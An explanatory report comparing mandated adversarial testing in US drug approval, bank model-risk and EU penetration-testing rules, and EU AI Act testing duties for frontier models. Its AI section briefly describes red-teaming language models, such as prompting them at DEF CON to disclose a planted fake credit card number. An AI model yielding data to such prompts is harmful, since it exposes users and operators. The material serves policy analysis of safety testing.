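# Mandated Adversarial Testing in Drug, Financial and AI Regulation: Who Tests, How Much Is Enough, and What Audits Catch

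## What mandated adversarial testing means in three fields

Adversarial testing is testing that deliberately tries to make a product fail or cause harm. Governments require some form of it, or press for it, in several industries. A company that wants to sell a new drug must first look for the injuries the drug might cause. Bank supervisors expect banks to look for flaws in their mathematical models for pricing loans and measuring risk, and European Union law makes some financial firms undergo simulated attacks on their computer systems. Since August 2025 the EU has also required adversarial testing from the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models.

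Most product testing has the opposite aim, which is to show that the product works. A firm runs the product under the conditions it was designed for and compares the results with the design. One test programme can include both kinds of testing. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the US supervisor of national banks, tells banks to check a model's accuracy and also to feed it extreme values to find where it stops being reliable. A mortgage model could pass the accuracy check for years and still fail when given extreme values.

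### What a clean result is worth

A test that misses a real flaw gives a false negative. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 1,000, and the company tries it on 300 people. The chance that none of them suffers liver failure is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 74%. An honest trial would therefore probably report no liver failures, even though the drug would injure about 1,000 of every million people who took it.

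If none of *n* patients suffers the harm, statisticians estimate that the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. They get this by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *p* is the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, *p* is about 3/*n*. For 300 patients, the upper limit is one in 100, ten times the true rate in the example. The company would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case.

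*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety staff use this "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the rate of a harm that never appeared in the trials. The rule accounts only for the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling evidence on harms, advises asking of any zero how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly the investigators looked. If nobody measured liver function, having more patients in the trial gives little reassurance about liver damage.

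### Drugs: safety studies and a hostile reader

Drug law rarely uses the word "adversarial". The closest equivalents are safety studies that search for harm and reviews in which an official examines a company's evidence for reasons to refuse approval. The thalidomide disaster, which led to the modern US rules, involved both.

The German company Chemie-Grünenthal released thalidomide as a sedative in the late 1950s, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until it was banned in November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, a history of the drug. By then it had caused an estimated 10,000 cases of missing or shortened limbs in newborn children. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers predict human doses from animal ones, attributes the failure to the use of rodents in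 the original toxicology work, because they were largely resistant to this effect. *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy* reports that mice showed none of the typical deformities at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while 0.5 milligrams is enough to harm a human embryo. Testing more mice would therefore have strengthened the false negative instead of revealing the harm.

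Testing thalidomide in more species might not have revealed the danger. International guidelines now call for reproductive tests in two species, typically a rodent and a non-rodent. But *Are animal models predictive for humans?* reports that scientists later gave thalidomide to about ten strains of rats, 15 strains of mice and 11 breeds of rabbits, among other animals, and produced birth defects only occasionally, even though the human cases had already shown them what to look for. A second species helps if it shares humans' sensitivity to the drug, and in 1957 nobody knew which species did.

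The hostile reader was Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Clarke recalls in *50 Years Ago*, an FDA account of the episode, that Canada and 20 European and African countries had already approved the drug when Kelsey took up the application. Kelsey judged the safety data incomplete and kept refusing approval while the company pressed for it. According to Clarke, the reports of birth defects came afterwards, so Kelsey had not needed to know about that harm to refuse the application.

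Thalidomide reached American patients despite the refusal. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* reports that the company had already sent the drug to 1,200 American doctors without the agency's knowledge, and ties 17 births of deformed infants to it. About 20,000 American patients had taken it in what *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes as an unregulated clinical trial. The 1938 law then in force also let a company start selling a drug if the FDA did not act within 60 days.

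Congress ended that default in October 1962. Under the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, a drug could reach the market only after the FDA had approved it, and companies had to prove its effectiveness with evidence from "adequate and well-controlled" studies by qualified experts. Companies already had a duty to show safety, according to the introduction to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, an interview with the agency's historian. The law was therefore largely about effectiveness, although a safety disaster had prompted it. For adversarial testing, the more important change was probably the end of approval by silence, because it gave a sceptical reviewer the final decision.

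### Banks: challenged models and attacked systems

The rules on bank models responded to problems at many banks rather than to a single catastrophe. The OCC's *Model Validation* (2000), a bulletin to national banks, reported that models had become routine in credit scoring, trading and the valuation of complex assets as computing grew cheaper. Supervisors had seen several banks seriously damage their profits and reputations by relying on wrong prices or stretching a model's results too far, and many more escape large losses "only fortuitously". They also described how someone could deliberately hide a trading loss or a breach of a risk limit by modestly changing the assumed volatility of interest rates, which senior managers would generally not see.

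Over the following decade banks applied models to more complex products and to measuring risk across the whole firm. New capital rules, which drew on the framework of the Basel Committee (an international body of bank supervisors), encouraged this. The Federal Reserve and OCC responded in their 2011 guidance with a principle they called "effective challenge", meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limits and get the model changed. These critics need technical competence, enough influence in the bank that someone acts on their findings, and the right incentives, which are stronger when the critics are separate from the developers. The regulators did not rely solely on a model's users to challenge it, because users are less likely to question an error that works in their favour.

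The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the longer 2011 guidance in April 2026, keeps the concept of effective challenge. It is only loosely a mandate, because the agencies state that a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practice. The word "adversarial" does not appear in the guidance, and the passage on testing no longer mentions extreme inputs. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice issued the same day, said only that supervisors planned to ask for information about how banks use these types of AI.

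In the EU, some financial firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), a covert simulated attack on their live systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how it should run. An outside intelligence provider first studies who might attack the firm and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. Almost nobody at the firm knows about the test, because security staff who expected an attack would be more alert. If the testers get stuck, a small group of insiders can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can still try the later stages of the attack. TLPT also tests the firm's people and procedures, whereas an ordinary penetration test often examines one system in isolation. It can crash systems that customers depend on, so the Commission limits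 it to firms where the authorities think the risk is worthwhile.

### AI: a word from war games

Red-teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs act as an attacker or misuser would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game adopted by the Prussian army in 1812, where red pieces stood for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency took up the method in the 1980s to test the security of classified computer systems, and commercial security firms followed.

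AI developers borrowed the term "red-teaming" from computer security, and its meaning changed. At the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2023, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models by typing prompts, at an event the White House co-hosted. One challenge was to get a model to reveal a fake credit card number. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, pointed out in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that this is more like stress-testing software than breaking into a network, and that it leaves out attacks such as stealing the model itself. CSET also warned lawmakers that a duty to "red-team" would be open to wide interpretation without a shared definition.

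Official definitions of red-teaming differ. The US standards institute, NIST, defines it in its entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often in collaboration with the developer. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, reserves the term for third-party evaluation in *AI Red Teaming*. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of systemic-risk models, the general-purpose models in the Act's strictest tier, to conduct and document "adversarial testing", and its *Annex XI* (2024) gives red-teaming as an example. Under *Recital 114*, the testers may come from inside or outside the company. Attacks on a model by its developer's own employees therefore count as red-teaming in the ordinary EU sense but not under CISA's definition.

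Majumdar and colleagues object to testing only the finished model. They want red teams to question a project from its conception, including whether it needs AI at all, and to examine the people and systems around the model. This is closer to the military exercise but much harder to write into law, because a regulator can more easily request the record of an attack on a model than proof that a company questioned its own assumptions.

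### Four questions for any mandate

These disputes are about what a firm must test and who may test it. A mandate must also specify how much testing is enough and who checks the report. The table summarizes the answers for US drug law, US and European finance, and the EU's AI law.

| | Drugs (US) | Finance (US and EU) | AI models (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be tested? | Every new drug | Risk models (US) and live systems (EU) | Models with systemic risk |
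| Who may test? | Qualified experts | In-house or hired specialists | Internal or independent external testers |
| How much is enough? | "Adequate and well-controlled" studies | Effort scaled to the risk | Protocols that reflect the "state of the art" |
| Who checks the report? | FDA reviewers | Internal audit (US) or a public authority (EU) | The European Commission |

The third row is the vaguest. The closest thing to a numerical standard in these texts is the 12-week minimum for test attacks on financial firms. That minimum measures the testers' effort, and a team could meet it by working only on the wrong part of the firm.

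### Tests, audits and accreditation

People often use "audit" for three different kinds of outside review. A product test checks whether the product fails. A compliance audit checks whether the firm did what a law or its own written policy requires. Accreditation is an outside body's judgement, usually made in advance, that the testers are competent to do this kind of work.

Bank supervisors have long separated testing from auditing. In its 2000 bulletin, the OCC assigned model testing to validators who were as independent as possible from the model's builders. Internal auditors were to make sure that the validators followed the bank's policy and that no model went into use without their approval. The Federal Reserve keeps that division in the 2026 guidance, where auditors generally judge whether the bank's practices are rigorous rather than repeat the validation.

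A good result in one of these jobs does not carry over to the others. The OCC noted that wrong input data can make a model's output useless, and that an otherwise sound validation will not necessarily reveal the problem. An auditor could then find every signature genuine and in place on a model with useless output, because the policy did not require anyone to check the data.

The EU's simulated attacks bring all three jobs close together. The testers attack the firm. A public authority follows each phase and issues an attestation if the firm has met the requirements. The attestation is a finding about compliance, not about how good the firm's defences are. The testers must meet criteria for skill and experience, but meeting them doesn't give testers a standing licence, as accreditation would. The firm picks its testers for each test, and the authority has a say in the choice. If a firm can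 show that no provider meets all the criteria, the European Commission lets it hire one that falls short, provided the firm deals with the added risk and the authority assesses the gaps.

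## What drug and bank rules require, and who can refuse

The FDA can keep a drug off the market because the company tested it too little, even without evidence that the drug is dangerous. US bank supervisors have no comparable power over most of the models that banks use. EU authorities can order a bank to undergo a simulated attack, but the bank keeps serving customers during the test, and a poor result does not close it.

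### Drugs: from animals to the first volunteers

The company that develops a drug, pays for its trials and applies for approval is called the sponsor. It first tests the drug's safety in cell cultures and animals. International guidelines generally call for repeated doses in two species, one of them a non-rodent, for at least as long as people will take the drug in the planned trial. Pathologists then examine the animals' organs. Other studies test for damage to genes and for effects on the heart, breathing and nervous system. Most of this work must follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules on how laboratories staff, run and record safety studies.

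The animal results also help set the first human dose. Under FDA guidance from 2005, toxicologists usually take the highest dose that caused no significant harm in animals, adjust it for body size and divide the result by at least ten. For mice, the adjustment means dividing the dose per kilogram by about 12.

Thalidomide shows how far off such a calculation can be. The dose that did not cause the typical deformities in mice converts to about 33 milligrams per kilogram for a human, about 65 times the dose that can harm an embryo. The formula is meant for choosing doses for adult volunteers, not for detecting birth defects, but its safety margin assumes that humans are not vastly more sensitive than the animals. Sponsors are supposed to use the most sensitive species, but they can choose only from those they have tested.

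Before giving the drug to anyone, the sponsor sends the FDA an "investigational new drug application" with the animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. An ethics board must also approve the trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin. Starting a trial therefore does not require the FDA's explicit approval, although Congress ended approval by default for sales in 1962. The FDA can stop a trial with a "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge that risk. It can also impose a hold on a trial that is already running.

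Human testing usually has three phases:

- **Phase 1** typically involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Researchers study how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises.
- **Phase 2** involves up to several hundred patients who have the disease. Researchers look for early signs that the drug works, and for common short-term side effects.
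- **Phase 3** involves several hundred to several thousand patients, and provides most of the evidence on whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

Sponsors commonly meet FDA staff before phase 3 to discuss its design, so the agency can object to a weak test before it starts. During the trials, the sponsor must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious and unexpected reaction it suspects the drug caused, or within seven days if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening.

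### The application and the grounds for refusal

The sponsor then files a new drug application, which must include full reports of its safety and effectiveness studies. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, it then aims to finish its review within ten months, or six if the drug has priority. Vaccines, antibodies and other biological products go through a similar process but need a licence under a separate statute.

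A team of physicians, statisticians, toxicologists and other specialists reviews the application. The sponsor must supply data on individual patients as well as its own summaries, and FDA statisticians use the patient data to rerun the main analyses and try others. They might count patients who dropped out as treatment failures, or combine several diagnoses that could all be signs of the same injury. This is the most adversarial part of the process, because the reviewers have no stake in the drug's success and can search for the analysis that is least favorable to it. But they generally do not run their own trials, so they cannot fill in measurements that the sponsor's doctors never took.

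For difficult decisions, the FDA may convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who discuss the evidence at a public meeting and often vote, but the agency does not have to follow the vote. In November 2020, ten members of one committee voted that the main trial of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, was not primary evidence that it worked. One member was uncertain and nobody voted in favour. The FDA approved the drug the following June through a faster route that relies on indirect signs of benefit, and three committee members resigned.

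Section 505(d) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the FDA to refuse an application if the sponsor's reports do not include "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe for the use proposed on its label. The agency must also refuse if the tests show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. Uncertainty therefore counts against the sponsor, as it did when Kelsey refused thalidomide.

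The phrase "all methods reasonably applicable" comes without a list of tests, so the standard can rise as science improves. Once a better test for heart damage exists, the FDA can ask for it without a new law. But neither side can be certain the set of tests is complete. Reviewers can demand only tests that someone has thought of, and they must decide which of those are too slow or impractical to count as "reasonably applicable."

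Whether a drug counts as safe also depends on what it is used for. The FDA may accept severe side effects in a drug for a fatal cancer that it would not accept in a headache pill. Once a drug is on sale, doctors can legally prescribe it for other conditions, even if nobody has tested whether the benefits outweigh the risks for those conditions.

A sponsor whose application fails gets a letter listing the deficiencies. It can do more tests and reapply, or ask for a hearing, but it cannot sell the drug in the meantime. Section 505(a) bars anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines without an approved application, and violators can face criminal charges. Because delay costs money, sponsors have a strong reason to do the tests reviewers want.

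### Fewer animals and fewer trials

The FDA has recently begun to ask for less animal testing. Congress allowed for this in December 2022 by removing an explicit reference to animal tests from the statute. Sponsors may now use cell-based tests, computer models or "organ chips", which are small devices lined with living human cells. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to make animal studies the exception within three to five years, starting with monoclonal antibodies, which are laboratory-made proteins that bind to a chosen target. In December 2025 it issued draft guidance that would let sponsors of some of these antibodies skip six-month toxicity tests in monkeys.

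One argument for the change is that animal tests can give false negatives. An antibody designed to fit a human protein may not bind to the monkey version, in which case a healthy monkey is weak evidence of safety. But a whole animal can reveal damage in an organ nobody suspected, such as kidney damage that a liver chip would miss. Section 505(d) still applies whichever methods a sponsor chooses, so reviewers can reject a set of tests that leaves too much out.

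The second change is to the number of pivotal trials required, which are the trials that supply the main evidence that a drug works. The 1962 law referred to "investigations" in the plural, and the FDA long took this to mean that a sponsor normally needed two. Since 1997 the agency has had explicit authority to accept one trial plus confirming evidence, and it has often done so for cancers and rare diseases. In early 2026 its leaders announced that one trial plus confirming evidence would become the default.

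They argued that modern trials are more precise and that researchers understand the biology of drugs better than they did in the 1960s. But a second trial can expose a mistake peculiar to the first, such as a badly run clinic or an unusual group of patients. It also tests the drug on more people, so a rare injury is more likely to appear. Suppose 1,500 people take a drug in each of two trials and none of them suffers liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. With only one of those trials, the limit would be one in 500. A sponsor could make up the difference with a single larger trial, but it would save less.

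### Bank models: a standard without a penalty

Banks decide for themselves whether most of their models are good enough to use. For 15 years, US examiners judged those decisions against SR 11-7, guidance the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in 2011. The OCC notes that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. Under SR 11-7, banks were to keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers validate them, and review each one at least once a year. The guidance was never law, but banks treated it much like law because examiners could criticize them for falling short.

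All three agencies issued its replacement, SR 26-2, on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve expects it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, but not simple spreadsheet arithmetic.

SR 26-2 keeps the three main parts of validation from 2011. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts how many mortgage borrowers will default:

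- **Conceptual soundness:** Validators examine the model's design, assumptions and data. They might ask why it treats house prices in different cities as if they rose and fell independently.
- **Outcomes analysis:** They compare the model's estimates with what happened. If the model predicted that 2% of borrowers would default and 5% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** The bank checks whether the model still works as conditions change. It may have begun lending to self-employed people, who barely appear in the data used to build the model.

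Only the first of these can be finished before the model goes into use. Developers can test a model on past loans they did not use to build it, but they will not know how it handles the next recession until one happens.

The agencies say that validation "generally occurs prior to a model's first use". They allow exceptions, such as when the bank has an urgent business need. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limits, tell the people affected and consider restricting the model's use. The bank decides what is urgent, whereas a drug company with an urgent business need would still have to wait for the FDA.

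The people in a bank who carry out effective challenge have the role closest to an FDA reviewer's, but SR 26-2 does not give them a veto. The agencies now say that good validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". A bank could probably put validators in the same department as developers and still follow the guidance, as long as the validators stayed objective. That may suit a bank with few modelling experts, but it makes independence harder for an examiner to check, because reporting lines are easier to verify than objectivity.

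The bank also decides which models need thorough testing. It judges how "material" each one is by its purpose and how much business depends on it. For an immaterial model, listing it and monitoring its performance may be enough. This spares banks from spending months on trivial tools, but a bank that underestimates a model's importance will test it too little. The agencies ask banks to consider their models together as well as individually, because several minor models could share the same faulty assumption.

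Many banks buy models from outside companies, which may refuse to hand over the code or data. The Federal Reserve says the principles of validation still apply, and that the bank should learn what it can about the model's design and compare its results with actual outcomes. A bank's validator may have to test the model without seeing its code or data, whereas an FDA reviewer who lacked the data behind a drug's safety claims could refuse approval.

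### When an examiner can object

Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring SR 26-2, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an "unsafe or unsound" practice. Four months later, the OCC and the FDIC narrowed that exception with a joint rule, which the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) summarizes. The rule limits "unsafe or unsound" to imprudent practices that have materially harmed a bank's finances, are likely to do so if they continue, or present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.

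The rule sets a slightly lower bar for a "matter requiring attention", the formal criticism examiners use most often to make a bank fix a problem. An examiner may issue one if a practice is imprudent and "could reasonably be expected to" cause that kind of financial damage, or if the bank has broken a banking law. For lesser weaknesses, the examiner can offer a "supervisory observation", and the bank decides what to do about it. The rule took effect on November 2, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to the law firm Crowell's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

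Under SR 11-7, an examiner could object to a bank's use of a pricing model simply because the bank had not validated it. Now the examiner must explain how the missing validation could materially harm the bank's finances, and may not be able to, since validation is how the bank would have discovered whether the model was dangerous. Under Section 505(d), by contrast, missing tests are a reason to refuse a drug even if no one can say what they would have found.

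Comptroller of the Currency Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, explained the change in a news release (OCC, 2026), saying that examiners should put material financial risks and substantive violations of law ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. An examiner who spends a week on missing signatures has less time for a portfolio that could make the bank fail. The rule also lets examiners act on smaller harms at larger or riskier banks. But testing records are largely process and documentation, and gaps in them are often the only warning before a loss. The rule judges harm mainly by the effect on the bank's own finances, so if a model treated customers badly without costing the bank much, examiners could issue a formal criticism only if that treatment broke a law.

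Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to drop the higher bar, arguing that it could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI risks.

### AI in banks: a promised request and an examiners' guide

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers simpler forms of machine learning. It leaves banks to choose suitable controls for whatever it excludes. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026) on May 1, Vice Chair for Supervision Michelle Bowman said that banks were relying on their existing risk-management frameworks for AI, and that regulators should assess whether their own guidance was "fit for the future".

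In April, the agencies promised a request for information on AI in "the near future". It was still only planned on July 9, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consulting firm CRA, and it is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since. By June, examiners had already begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to a Reuters report summarized in PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026).

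On November 4 the OCC published a guide for its examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The agency took the term "super intelligence" from a recent executive order and uses it for everything it used to call artificial intelligence, so the guide is about ordinary AI systems. The OCC (2026) framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It has 16 components, including testing, human oversight, cybersecurity and independent challenge.

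The guide's main idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however advanced the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. This is a sensible way to decide where to test hardest, and it corrects a weakness in SR 26-2, whose scope depends partly on how a system works.

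The guide does not require banks to do any of this testing. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the guide creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The summary lists many things that a bank "may" do, such as documenting a system's intended purpose or assessing a new use before deployment. An examiner who found that a bank had done none of them would still have to meet the standard in the August rule before issuing a formal criticism.

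### Models that need permission

Supervisors do have a veto over one group of models, those that some large banks are allowed to build to calculate how much capital they need. Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors are affected. A bank that uses its own models has an incentive to underestimate risk, because less capital usually means higher returns for shareholders.

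Under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank needs its supervisor's prior permission to use its own credit-risk models to calculate its capital requirements. The European Central Bank decides for the largest banks in the euro area. The bank must also have used broadly similar rating systems in its own risk management for at least three years, so the supervisor can see how they performed in practice. Material changes to the models also need permission.

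Approval of a bank's own capital model is the closest thing in banking to drug approval, but a refusal does much less damage. A bank without permission can continue lending and calculates its capital with a standard formula set by regulators. This fallback makes it easier for supervisors to be strict. A refusal also blocks only the model's use for capital, and the three-year requirement assumes that the bank was already relying on such ratings for other decisions before it applied. US capital rules have also required approval for banks' own models, so the need for approval depends more on whether a model is used for capital than on whether the bank is in Europe or America.

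The UK and Canada have general standards for bank models that are closer to SR 11-7. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, put its statement SS1/23 into effect in May 2024. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and it covers all the models those banks use, with no exclusion for AI. The regulator expects the banks to keep an inventory of their models, grade them by risk, have them independently validated and name a senior manager who is accountable for the whole system.

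Canada's bank supervisor issued the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. It applies to banks, insurers and other federally regulated financial institutions, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. Both countries therefore expect banks to validate the kinds of AI that the US agencies left out, but neither requires a bank to get approval for each model before using it.

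### A simulated attack, step by step

A threat-led penetration test examines a financial firm that is already operating, and it begins when a public authority tells the firm it must be tested. The European Commission requires tests of systemically important banks, the clearing houses and depositories that financial markets depend on, the leading trading venues, and the largest insurers. Payment companies must also be tested if they handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. The authority can exempt a firm whose risks do not justify a test, and it can add firms of other types. The parent law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act, generally requires a test every three years.

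The main steps have the following time limits.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Firm submits a project plan and code name | Within 3 months of the notice |
| Firm submits the proposed scope | Within 6 months of the notice |
| Outside provider studies likely attackers | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Testers attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Testers submit their report | Within 4 weeks of the end of the attack |
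| Defenders report, and both sides replay the attack | Within 10 weeks of the end of the attack |
| Firm submits a summary and a repair plan | Within 8 weeks of the authority confirming that both reports are complete |

A firm that used all the time allowed would take more than a year to get from the notice to the repair plan. Attackers' methods could change considerably in that time.

The firm proposes which critical functions to test, such as processing payments. It considers how much customers and other firms depend on each function, how easily others could replace it, and its symbolic or political importance. These criteria favour functions whose failure would do the most damage, which are not necessarily those with the weakest defences. The firm's board approves the scope, and then the authority does.

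A small "control team" inside the firm manages the test and keeps it secret from everyone except the board, the testers, the intelligence provider and the authority. If a defender notices the attack and raises the alarm, the control team keeps the response from escalating.

**Choosing the attacks.** An outside intelligence provider proposes scenarios based on real groups that might attack the firm. The head of the control team selects at least three, with advice from the testers and the authority. At most one may be speculative, such as an attack that nobody has yet seen but that seems likely in future. The others therefore stay close to known threats, which makes the test realistic but less likely to reveal a weakness to a new kind of attack.

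**Attacking.** The testers write a plan with objectives called "flags", such as reaching a particular database. The control team and the authority must both approve the plan. The testers then study the firm and its staff, prepare their tools and try to break into its systems, sometimes by deceiving employees. They try to move from the first system they compromise to more valuable ones. They report progress at least once a week.

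If the defenders catch the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the authority has to validate. As a last resort, the testers and defenders can finish the exercise together. The time they spend working together counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a test can meet it without 12 weeks of covert attack.

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers and defenders replay it move by move, then work together on the weaknesses found and on questions the testers did not get to examine. For each finding, the firm's repair plan must identify the root cause, the proposed fix, who is responsible for the fix, and the risks of not fixing the problem.

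The authority can withhold its attestation if the firm broke the rules of the test, for instance by failing to keep the test secret. A firm can still receive an attestation if its testers reached every target.

The authority can therefore refuse a narrow scope, a poor intelligence report, a weak plan or unqualified testers. These refusals all concern the quality of the test, whereas the FDA can also reject the product. Shutting down the payment system of a bank that millions of people use every day might do more harm than the flaw the testers found, so the rules concentrate on repair. The Commission wants firms to treat the test as a learning experience, and it encourages authorities not to let officials supervise a firm while they manage its test. Supervisors see the results afterwards and work with the test managers to interpret the findings and the repair plan.

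## What AI laws and guidance require before release

A developer can release a general-purpose AI model in the EU, the US or Britain without government approval. The EU comes closest to drug law because it requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially. Some US states require developers to publish an account of their testing but let them choose the tests. The US and British governments also test models that developers choose to submit.

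| Force | Instrument | What a developer must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Conduct and document adversarial testing | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Duty to publish | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a safety framework and an account of its tests | California's since January 2026, New York's from January 2027 |
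| Voluntary tests | US Executive Order 14409, UK AI Security Institute | Nothing, but it may offer early access | US tests complete since August 2026, UK tests under way since 2023 |
| Guidance | Documents from NIST | Nothing | Published since 2024, some only as drafts |

China is stricter about permission, since companies there must test a public chatbot against a national standard and register it before launch.

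### The EU's duty to test

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can add others. The developer must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks.

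*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the main risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights and loss of human control of AI. A developer that tested only whether its model would help hackers would leave out most of these risks.

Article 55 does not set a minimum number of attacks, a pass mark or a deadline for the testing. Recital 114, which helps explain the law but creates no duties, calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, so a developer that waited until after release would have a weak case.

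The phrase "state of the art" works much like "all methods reasonably applicable" in US drug law, but a drug's sponsor learns what that phrase means before the drug goes on sale. An AI developer can talk to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but it can release its model before the office has decided whether the tests were good enough.

### The Code of Practice and the model report

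A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a more detailed way to comply. Most large Western developers signed it that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the testing commitments. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way.

The Code requires a developer to finish a safety framework at least two weeks before launch and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In the framework, the developer explains how it will assess risks and when during development it will run lighter tests. The developer then works out how the model could cause each kind of harm and tests whether it would.

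The Code's methods include adversarial testing, standard benchmarks, simulations and studies that measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with the model's help. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, in which testers look for abilities or behaviour that nobody predicted, which a list of planned attacks would miss.

After the tests, the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable risk levels in advance and add a safety margin, partly in case the tests didn't reveal everything the model can do. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back. This rule can stop a release, but the developer that judges the risk also sets the threshold and runs most of the tests. A bank has similar freedom when it decides which of its models are important enough to validate thoroughly.

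Under the Code, the developer submits its evidence to the AI Office in a "model report", due by the time of release. The report covers the risks the developer looked for, the tests it ran, any external evaluations and the safeguards it added. A developer acting in good faith can send an interim report and submit the full one up to 15 business days after that deadline, so the AI Office might receive the complete evidence three weeks after the public gets the model. By contrast, FDA reviewers usually have at least six months with an application before anyone can buy the drug.

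That delay matters more when a release is hard to undo. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw a model hosted on the developer's own servers, and the developer can switch it off. But once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy, so a check after release may come too late to prevent misuse.

### Fines and compliance talks

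The testing duty took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. The office can now demand documents, get access to a model and order a developer to fix problems. It can also request a recall in serious cases and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, but few of today's frontier models are that old.

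These powers make missing tests riskier for an AI developer than for an American bank. The Commission can fine a developer for not doing required tests, and it does not have to show first that the model was dangerous. This power is closer to Section 505(d) than to the August rule for US bank examiners, except that the AI developer may already be selling its product when the regulator objects.

The AI Office might not fine a developer right away, since WSGR Data Advisor reports that it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which are discussions about whether the developer is meeting the rules. The office began these talks before it could issue fines and said they might intensify once it could. They could get weak tests fixed faster than a formal case would, but outsiders, including other developers who could learn from the corrections, may never find out which tests were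 weak.

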